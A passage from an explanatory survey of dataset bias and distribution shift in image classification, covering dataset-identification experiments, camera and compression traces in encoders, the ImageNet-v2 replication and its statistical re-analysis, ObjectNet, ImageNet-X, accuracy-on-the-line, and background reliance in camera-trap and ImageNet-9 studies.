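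To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, instead of training a network to name datasets. DINOv2 was trained to give similar numbers for different crops and recolourings of the same picture, so they expected the numbers to depend mostly on content. They sorted the pictures into three groups with similar numbers, without using information about which dataset each came from. The best matching of groups to datasets was correct for 47.0% of pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the same method matched pictures to the kind of object with 81.8% accuracy. They concluded that the big web collections have similar content and that Name That Dataset greatly exaggerates their differences.

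### What clustering can miss

This kind of grouping, known as clustering, finds the largest differences among the pictures, and these may have nothing to do with the datasets. Suppose one dataset contains only dogs and another only cats, and half the pictures in each were taken indoors. A program that sorts the pictures into two groups might separate indoor from outdoor scenes. Its groups would then match the datasets no better than chance, even though anyone who can tell a dog from a cat could name the source of every picture.

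Saleknia and Sabokrou's own results show that clustering missed information that distinguishes the datasets. A linear classifier trained to name the datasets from the same DINOv2 numbers reached 66.9%, about 20 points more than clustering. The extra accuracy might come from content or from size traces, and another of their experiments shows that size traces can have this effect. They enlarged DataComp pictures with a program, leaving the content unchanged, and then tried to tell the enlarged pictures from the originals. A linear classifier was right 76.6% of the time, while clustering was right 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing.

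They count this in favour of clustering, because the difference it missed had nothing to do with content. But a linear classifier could find that difference in the numbers, and clustering could miss a modest difference in content in the same way. DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect size traces to be fainter than large differences in content, but no reason to expect them to be fainter than small ones.

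Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried every number of groups from two to ten, and the groups still matched the datasets poorly. This makes it less likely that they overlooked a few large categories. The datasets may still differ within categories, since pictures on the web have far more than ten kinds of subject.

The captions provide a separate check. Zeng and colleagues' program named the right dataset from a single-sentence caption 63.8% of the time, and traces of resizing probably couldn't affect a caption, except perhaps one that mentioned blur. The difference in content therefore seems larger than the clustering score suggests. Saleknia and Sabokrou accept that there is some difference. They noticed that the pictures clustering had placed correctly included many people and indoor scenes from CC, products from DataComp and outdoor views from YFCC. Another network classified 84–86% of these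 pictures as fitting the theme for their dataset. This check was partly circular, because they had chosen the themes by looking at correctly placed pictures.

The datasets thus differ both in content and in the traces left by the pictures' original sizes, and the experiments don't show how much each difference contributed to the original accuracy of 84.7%. A more direct test would retrain the network on pictures of the same original size from all three datasets.

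### Differences that an object classifier can ignore

The networks in these experiments learned whatever distinguished the datasets because they were trained to name datasets. Object classifiers are trained to name objects, so a difference between datasets may not help them. Suppose every photograph in one collection had a copyright tag in the corner and no photograph in another did. A program could use the tag to tell the two collections apart perfectly. But a classifier trained on the first collection to distinguish horses from cars would gain nothing from the tag, because it would be on the horse and car photographs alike. In PASCAL, the tag was useful because it was on many of the horse photographs and helped predict the label.

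The same point can be made with a little arithmetic. Let M be the set of all images, with their correct labels, that a particular classifier gets wrong. If P_A(M) is the share of dataset A that falls in this set, and P_B(M) is the share of dataset B, then

fall in accuracy from A to B = P_B(M) − P_A(M)

The images outside M can differ completely between the two datasets without affecting the classifier's accuracy, as long as they make up the same share of each. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain a result on tabular data. On four datasets, programs designed to detect a shift easily distinguished the new data from the old, scoring at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points.

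Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, separate detecting a shift from deciding whether it is harmful. To detect a shift, they train a program to tell old data from new and check whether it beats guessing. To judge whether the shift is harmful, they take the examples that the program is most confident are new, obtain correct labels for them, and test the original classifier on those. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, need no labels for the new data. They train further classifiers to agree with the original on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new. If these classifiers can be made to disagree more on the new data than on fresh examples of the old kind, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new data, and the original classifier may be unreliable.

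The theory of learning across datasets also leaves room for harmless differences. A well-known result from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, can be written as

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error of a classifier h on the source data, which it was trained on, and ε_T(h) is its error on the target data. The term d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs are, and λ is the lowest combined error a single classifier of the same type could achieve on both. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), researchers can estimate d(S, T) from how well a classifier separates the two datasets, much as in Name That Dataset. The result sets only an upper limit on the target error. If the datasets are easy to separate, the limit is high, but the actual error may still be low.

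*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi et al., 2015) gives a real example with two datasets, one of toys and one of real objects. A linear classifier working from a neural network's features could almost always tell which dataset an image came from. A car classifier using the same kind of features had an average precision of 90.9% when trained on the toys and tested on the real objects, and 93.8% the other way round. For cows, the scores were only 5.3% and 10.4%. The datasets were equally easy to tell apart in both cases, so this alone could not have predicted which classifiers would fail.

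Tommasi and colleagues suggest that cows are harder because they vary more in shape, but the pictures without cows mattered too. When the researchers took the cow-free pictures from the training dataset instead of the test dataset, the score of the classifier trained on real cows and tested on toys rose from 10.4% to 47.4%. The classifier trained on toy cows improved much less, from 5.3% to 11.0%. Negative set bias therefore explains much of at least one of the failures.

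Classifiers trained on datasets that are easier to identify sometimes transfer less well, as *Learning to Unlearn* (2018) found with collections of brain scans. Accuracy can also drop when two datasets are hard to tell apart. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the best network told a rebuilt test set from the original with 53.1% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, yet object classifiers did clearly worse on the rebuilt set.

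### Camera and processing traces

Many object classifiers are built on encoders, general-purpose networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The size traces raise the question of whether any information about the camera or the file in those numbers affects which object the classifier reports. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in 47 encoders.

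They first checked whether the encoders' output contained the traces. They saved photographs at six levels of JPEG compression and trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the numbers an encoder produced. With the best encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time, against 17% for guessing. The camera was harder to identify, but even with 95% of each photograph covered to hide its content, a classifier using some encoders could identify the manufacturer more than 30% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The traces were generally strongest in encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

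To test the effect on object recognition, Ramos and colleagues gave each test picture the label of the training pictures whose numbers were most similar to its own. They then varied the processing in several ways, such as by changing the compression.

| Processing of the training pictures | Effect on object accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the same as each other, but different from the test picture | Usually a slight fall |
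| Assigned at random | Usually a slight fall |
| Same as the test picture only for pictures of the same kind of object | A clear rise for sensitive encoders |
| Same as the test picture only for pictures of other kinds of object | A clear fall for sensitive encoders |

In the first row, the training and test pictures are effectively two datasets that a program could tell apart by their compression, yet object recognition hardly suffers. The traces matter when they are linked to the labels, because a picture of the wrong object can then seem more similar to the test picture than a picture of the right one. The last two rows are artificial extremes, since the researchers had to prepare a separate training set for every test picture. They show how the traces can affect an object classifier, but ordinary collections rarely have such a perfect link between traces and labels.

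In a second experiment, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same thing. Some encoders were almost always right when all the wrong options came from the other type of camera, but their accuracy could fall below 85% when the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the first photograph.

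Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, then looked at how encoders come to depend on such traces. They chose 22 ways of compressing a JPEG and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. In each version of the training set, a certain percentage of the images had the compression assigned to their class, and the rest had one chosen at random. They trained a standard network on each version.

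When compression was unrelated to the classes, it could barely be detected from the network's internal numbers. As the connection grew stronger, compression became easier to detect and influenced the network's answers more. A strong connection noticeably reduced accuracy on the ordinary test images, but a weak one did not. On test images compressed according to the same scheme as the training images, accuracy rose instead. The network had learned a shortcut, and because the researchers controlled the connection, there is good evidence that the connection caused the shortcut. The network also became more sensitive to resizing, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

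Real datasets have weaker connections of this kind. Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between compression and class on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and found 0.047 in the competition version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, though the two versions also differ in their images and classes. In a collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Like the association between cows and grass, this one probably also holds outside the dataset. When the researchers trained networks on subsets of this collection, stronger links between camera settings and subject made the networks more sensitive to the camera.

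They also tried to reduce the dependence by randomly changing the colours of the training images, blurring some of them and turning some grey. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet images with these changes was less sensitive to the traces, and its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. The traces may have caused some of the earlier errors, but the changes also make a network less likely to rely on colour and fine texture, which are poor guides to what a sketch shows.

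## New test photographs for ImageNet classes

A classifier trained on ImageNet ought to work on new photographs of the same classes. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2019. One rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new photographs and tried to keep everything else the same. The other deliberately varied the room, the camera angle and the object's orientation. Classifiers did much worse on both sets, but later re-analyses traced a large part of each drop in accuracy to how the researchers had chosen or framed the photographs.

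### Rebuilding the test set

For almost ten years, researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet images and kept whichever did best. Some of the winners might have suited those particular images and been no better on others. To find out, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a second test set, now usually called ImageNet-v2, which they describe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

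Recht and colleagues closely followed the procedure used to build ImageNet. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers then chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies in the new set would match those in the old one.

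Every model did worse on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly where the field had been five years earlier. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as they had on the old images.

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

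L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here S is the old test set, D is the population of images it came from, and S′ and D′ are the new test set and its population. The last bracket is the luck of the draw, which with 10,000 images should be no more than about one point. The first bracket measures how far researchers had tailored their models to the old test images. If they had done this a lot, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The opposite happened:

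new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.11 additional points on the new one. Tailoring to the old test set might still have caused an equal drop in every model's accuracy, which would not affect the slope. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the drop occurred because the new images came from a slightly harder population.

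"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" gives good evidence that small choices matter. It describes three versions of the new test set, all made from the same pool of Flickr pictures, with wrongly labelled pictures removed from each by hand.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
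| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. The first row is puzzling because the old test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched pictures should have been about as easy as the old ones, or slightly easier.

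### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of this puzzle. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Recht and colleagues estimated this frequency from only about ten workers per picture, then matched the datasets on those estimates. The estimates were right on average, but matching on them still produced a harder test set.

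The reason is that ImageNet's makers had thrown out the pictures that most workers rejected, while the new Flickr pool still contained plenty of doubtful ones. Suppose a picture from each group gets an estimate of 0.75. The Flickr picture is probably a worse one whose estimate came out too high by chance, because its pool has many worse pictures. The ImageNet picture is more likely to be a better one whose estimate came out too low. Pairing them as equals therefore puts a harder picture in the new test set.

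Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. To find fair coins that "match" the rigged ones, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The chosen coins look exactly like the rigged ones on those flips, but in ten more flips, each will land heads about five times. Only new flips can reveal the mistake, so the selection frequencies that Recht and colleagues had used for matching gave no sign of a problem.

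A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool, a curve between 0 and 1 proportional to s^(α−1)(1 − s)^(β−1). In ImageNet it follows Beta(α + 1, β), which is the same curve multiplied by s and rescaled, so high values are more common. If n workers judge each picture, and researchers accept Flickr pictures in proportion to how much more common their estimates are in ImageNet than in the pool, the new test set has the distribution

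n/(n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Beta(α, β)

When k of the n workers select a picture, the chance of accepting it is proportional to α + k. A picture with true selection frequency s is selected by ns workers on average, so its overall chance of acceptance is proportional to α + ns. The ns term reproduces ImageNet's distribution. The α term is the same for every picture, even doubtful ones, so it adds an unfiltered sample of the pool.

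With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the new test set follows ImageNet's distribution and 29% follows the pool's. The average true frequency is 0.57, compared with 0.60 in ImageNet. With 40 workers, the pool's share falls to 9%, but it never reaches zero, however many workers are used. These values only illustrate the mechanism, since the real distributions are more complicated.

### How much of the drop remains

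Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the measurement with new workers. They showed all of ImageNet-v2 and part of the original test set, mixed together in the same grids, to 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers had screened the workers. The new pictures were almost five points harder to recognise than the old ones, although the earlier measurement had made them seem two points easier.

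They also looked for the bias in the data that Recht and colleagues had collected, where a change in workers could not have caused it. When they repeated the matching with five workers' opinions per picture instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause. They then matched on five workers' opinions, checked the result against the other workers' opinions, and found that the first five had overestimated the selection frequency by two to three points.

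To estimate how models would do on new pictures that were truly as easy as the old ones, they gave more weight to the new pictures with high selection frequencies. When they used the 40 workers' opinions directly, the average fall shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. This still matched pictures on a noisy measurement, though a less noisy one, so they made two further estimates. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6 points. A statistical model that represented the noise explicitly gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

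About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from harder pictures, so models do not lose 12 points on pictures people find just as easy. Recht and colleagues had already suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. The re-analysis supports their general explanation but removes most of the evidence for any further cause. It also weakens their argument about tailoring. After the correction, the slope of the line was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it was no longer clear that better models lost less. A constant loss from tailoring could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points.

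Other differences between the two sets could have the same effect. ImageNet's pictures had satisfied both the original workers and those in 2019, while the new pictures had satisfied only the 2019 workers. Some workers also select more pictures than others regardless of what they are shown, which adds noise that the correction does not account for.

The correction applies only to ImageNet. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. In a preliminary check, people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the models. The new pictures may therefore have been harder for the models but not for people.

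### ObjectNet and its cropped objects

People who post photographs online usually show a chair upright, from the front and somewhere a chair belongs. Barbu and colleagues designed ObjectNet to avoid these patterns. A phone app told each worker which object to photograph and which of four rooms, 50 rotations and three camera angles to use. The app showed the pose with an animated box, because a picture of a chair might have led workers to choose a similar chair. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object. ImageNet has classes for 113 of these, and six ImageNet-trained networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on those classes than on ImageNet.

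As evidence that the varied rooms, rotations and angles caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues reported that a network's accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 points between angles. However, they ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each class before averaging. This produces a gap even if the room makes no difference, because accuracy will be higher in some rooms by chance. Each class had about 41 photographs per room, and the network was right about 29% of the time. In a class with that accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The gap would be smaller in very easy or very hard classes, but most of the reported difference between rooms could still be noise. For the three angles, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points.

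Their stronger evidence comes from retraining the last layer of a network on eight ObjectNet photographs per class, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%. On 11 other datasets, the same amount of training had typically added about 37 points. With 64 photographs per class, the network still reached only 50%. A network can usually adapt quickly to a superficial difference, such as a new type of camera, so ObjectNet is probably difficult for a deeper reason. The unusual poses might be that reason, but small objects in untidy rooms would also be hard to learn from a few examples.

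Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the test mixed up two tasks. ImageNet's photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet's show a room with several objects in it. A network that outputs "desk" for a photograph of a mug on a desk is marked wrong, even though the photograph does show a desk. Borji therefore drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box.

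Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. But Borji's networks had done worse on the full photographs than those in the original study by Barbu and colleagues, possibly because Borji did not average predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on the cropped photographs was only 10 to 15 points higher than the scores published in that study. Borji estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to those scores, at least 15 points of the drop would remain.

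The re-analysis refutes the claim that room, rotation and angle caused the whole drop. It is less clear what should replace that claim, because cropping removes competing objects, enlarges the labelled object and hides most of the room all at once. If the networks were failing because they had never seen a hammer in a bedroom, cropping out the bedroom would also help, and the improvement would support the original explanation. Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too. Enlarging the object without hiding the room, or blanking out only the other objects, would separate these effects.

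In a longer version of the work, *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) found that networks trained and tested on objects cut out along their outlines did even better than networks given boxes. This suggests that even the little background inside a box can reduce accuracy. Borji also found ObjectNet photographs that were wrongly labelled or that people could barely recognise, including ones of a tennis racket and a shovel. Barbu and colleagues had reported human accuracy of about 95%, but they asked seven people which objects were in each scene, which is easier than naming an object from a crop.

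### Labelling what varies in a photograph

Selection frequency measures how hard a picture is, but not what makes it hard. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses, but had no labels to check these guesses. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) supplied such labels for the original test set. For each of the 50,000 images, a trained annotator marked how it differed from three typical images of the same class, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, lighting, texture and whether something was blocking the object. The researchers then used the annotator's written description to pick the main factor for each image.

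This makes it possible to calculate an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

One vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, classified 84% of all images correctly. It got about a third of images wrong when they showed an unusual texture, a blocked object or an unusual subcategory, such as an uncommon breed of dog. Its error rate for each of these was 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate of 16%. It made fewer errors than average when the main difference was the pose or the lighting. Across 2,200 models, the weak points were much the same regardless of design or training method.

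The annotators found a similar mix of factors in a sample of 12,000 training images, so these failures can occur without a distribution shift. As with the cows and camels, changing the mix of images can be enough to lower accuracy. If a network gets 33% of blocked objects wrong and 14% of everything else, raising the share of blocked objects from 10% to 40% lowers its accuracy from about 84% to 78%. Without labels for the factors, a researcher would see only the six-point drop and might look for a fault in the training data.

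Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that most models did relatively well on images that differed mainly in background or pose, two of the things ObjectNet varies. This doesn't contradict Barbu and colleagues' results, because a dog lying down is a much milder change of pose than a chair lying upside down on a bed. The effect of a single factor can depend heavily on how much it varies.

The labels describe the images without changing them, so they cannot establish causes. Images with an unusual texture may also be blurry, or show objects that are hard to name. The choice of typical images has a similar limitation, because the researchers used those that one network, ResNet-50, classified correctly with the most confidence. Some of the apparent weak points may also come from mistakes in ImageNet's own labels, since a model that correctly names the breed in a mislabelled photograph is marked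 wrong. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original labels against corrected ones from earlier work, the labels and the best models were least accurate for the same factors.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new images rises in a straight line with accuracy on the old ones, and this relationship holds well beyond ImageNet-v2. Taori and colleagues concluded that studies of robustness should take ordinary accuracy into account, because a model may do better on new images simply by being better on all images. Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on the original data across many datasets and kinds of shift, a pattern now called "accuracy on the line".

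Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

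For two test sets with different difficulties, this gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

The values of u and v depend only on the images, so they are the same for every classifier. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, u is 1 and v is negative. Setting v to −0.35 gives the last column of this table.

| Model | Old test set | ImageNet-v2 | Calculated from old score |
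|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The calculation uses one number for all five models and comes within a point and a half of each new score, without using any information about what the models had learned. The last row is a Fisher vector classifier, the older type of model that relied on copyright tags to find horses, and it works very differently from the networks above it.

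Suppose a new network scores 80% on the old test set and 69% on ImageNet-v2. The line predicts about 69% for any model that scores 80% on the old set, so the 11-point drop mostly reflects the choice of photographs rather than a shortcut specific to that network. A network that scored 80% and then 75% would be more interesting, because its accuracy would have fallen much less than is usual for models that start at 80%.

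The line does not prove that the classifiers use no shortcuts, however. "Difficulty" in this calculation covers anything that makes classifiers fail. If all of them used the background to a similar extent, photographs with unusual backgrounds would count as difficult and the scores could still form a line. Recht and colleagues warned against taking their model as the true explanation.

### When the line breaks

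Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on ordinary images do worse on shifted ones. In one experiment, they used satellite photographs in which the region of the world helped to predict the label, and added random errors to half of the training labels. They trained more than 400 models and tested them on photographs without this artificial link.

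Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted photographs. When the labels had no added errors, the two accuracies again rose together along the usual line, even though the link with region remained. The same was true, less clearly, of models that had not fitted all the wrong labels. The misleading feature therefore disrupted this relationship only when the models had also memorised label errors.

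To memorise a wrong label, a model has to find something that sets that image apart, and this will often be a detail with no connection to the class. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives weight to m irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the shift pushes those features against the weights, σ how much the shift varies, and C the highest score the classifier gives to any example on the positive side. Under certain conditions, the chance that the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

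Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ, M and σ all equal to 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the chance is at least 46% for 20 irrelevant features and at least 94% for 40. More training data usually improves accuracy on ordinary images, but it can make this problem worse if a fixed share of labels are wrong, because the model then has more mistakes to memorise and more irrelevant features to use.

Most datasets have wrong labels on far fewer than half their examples, but the experiments still show that the line is an observed regularity that can fail. Before using it to judge a model's drop in accuracy, a researcher needs to check that it holds for similar models trained on similar data.

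### Models trained on the web

All of these tests assume that the new photographs differ from those the model was trained on. This was a safe assumption when everyone trained on ImageNet, but many later models learned from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which may include upside-down chairs, sketches and the test photographs themselves. Barbu and colleagues anticipated the last problem and put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet photograph, so that people could search for copies in training sets.

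CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web, did far better than ImageNet-trained networks on several standard distribution-shift tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether this was because CLIP had trained on pictures similar to the test images. They removed the pictures in CLIP's training data that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training pictures were, then trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy, and they still did far better on the shifted images than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on unshifted images.

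Training images that closely resemble the test images therefore can't explain most of CLIP's advantage. But removing close matches to a test set of sketches leaves other sketches in the training data. A model could still learn from those what drawings generally look like, so sketches would be less of a shift for it than for a model trained almost entirely on photographs.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) raised the same concern about ImageNet-C, a popular benchmark made of ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage. They easily found pictures with this kind of damage in LAION, a huge web collection used for training. A model could therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it copes with unfamiliar images or because its training data included similar ones.

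They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The other four break it into bent vertical lines, add digital glitches, overlay geometric shapes or alter the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They applied each distortion at five strengths to pictures from 16 broad classes, such as birds and boats, and tested 58 models.

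Most models did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet-C, which Li and colleagues counted as one sign that the new distortions were less familiar. This is weak evidence by itself, because a picture can be hard for other reasons, such as stickers covering the object. They had two better pieces of evidence. LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was on a standard measure of the distance between sets of images (about 70 against 40). They also trained one large model on other pictures with the same six distortions, to test whether the pictures still contained enough information to be recognised.

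| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

A model trained on the distorted pictures could therefore recognise most of them, and the lack of such training explains much of the original difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that the trained model may have used cues that a person would not.

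They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models clearly beat the best person on pictures with stickers, geometric shapes or altered brightness. People and models did about equally well on the other three distortions, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognising distorted pictures. The models still made different mistakes from people. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means two observers agree about as often as chance would predict and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues infer that models use different strategies, probably including background cues, but did not test which cues they used.

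### Consistency across close variants

By late 2026, the strongest general-purpose models could answer most simple questions about pictures, so some researchers had begun to measure consistency instead of average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions, some with pictures, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

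Part of this fall is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started each group from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the questions were not a random sample of easy ones. Questions of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text or symbols.

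## Animals and birds on unusual backgrounds

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the standard example of a shortcut, a cow on a beach, with three photographs of cows. Each is shown with the five tags that a commercial tagging program was most confident in. The tags for a cow in a pasture included "cow" and "grass". The tags for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The tags for another cow by the sea included "mammal" but not "cow".

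These three photographs illustrate a possible failure but are too few to measure it, and the tagging program was not one of the networks that Beery and colleagues later tested. The tags for the beach were also correct, so "cow" might have ranked sixth, just below the five tags shown.

### Familiar and new locations

The main experiment used camera traps, which take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest and sorted the animals into 15 classes. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on odd-numbered days and from nine new locations.

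| Test pictures | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The network clearly did worse at new locations, but the background may not have been the reason. Locations also differ in the type of camera, its angle and the lighting. The two test sets had a similar mix of species overall, but the mix varied between locations. A network that recognised a location could therefore predict the animal most common there, which would help on odd-numbered days at familiar locations but not at new ones. This would be a different kind of reliance on the background from the one in the cow example.

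Cropping removes most of the background, but its effect depends on the measure. The gap between familiar and new locations shrank from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the background mattered a lot, but the relative increase in errors grew from 115% to 140%. Cropping also enlarges the animal and leaves some scenery around it, as it did with ObjectNet. Some of the remaining mistakes seem to come from the animals themselves. In one sequence, the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three pictures, and in another it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon".

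Finding an animal in new scenery was much easier than naming it. Programs that only had to draw a box around each animal had an average precision of about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones, and about 85% at both when they could use neighbouring pictures from the same sequence. More training pictures from the same ten locations hardly helped with naming. Training on all the pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%.

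Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to test models on a change of region, which alters even more things at once.

### Cutting objects out of ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the background more directly by editing ImageNet photographs. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs each. They called this collection ImageNet-9 and made seven altered versions of it.

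| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Replaced by a black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of background | Original |
| No-FG | Replaced by a black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From a photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From a photograph of the next class on the list |

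Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled 40–50% of photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the object. To find out whether networks trained on ordinary photographs use this information, Xiao and colleagues tested some on the altered versions. The table gives results for one design, ResNet-50, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on photographs from the nine broad classes.

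| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

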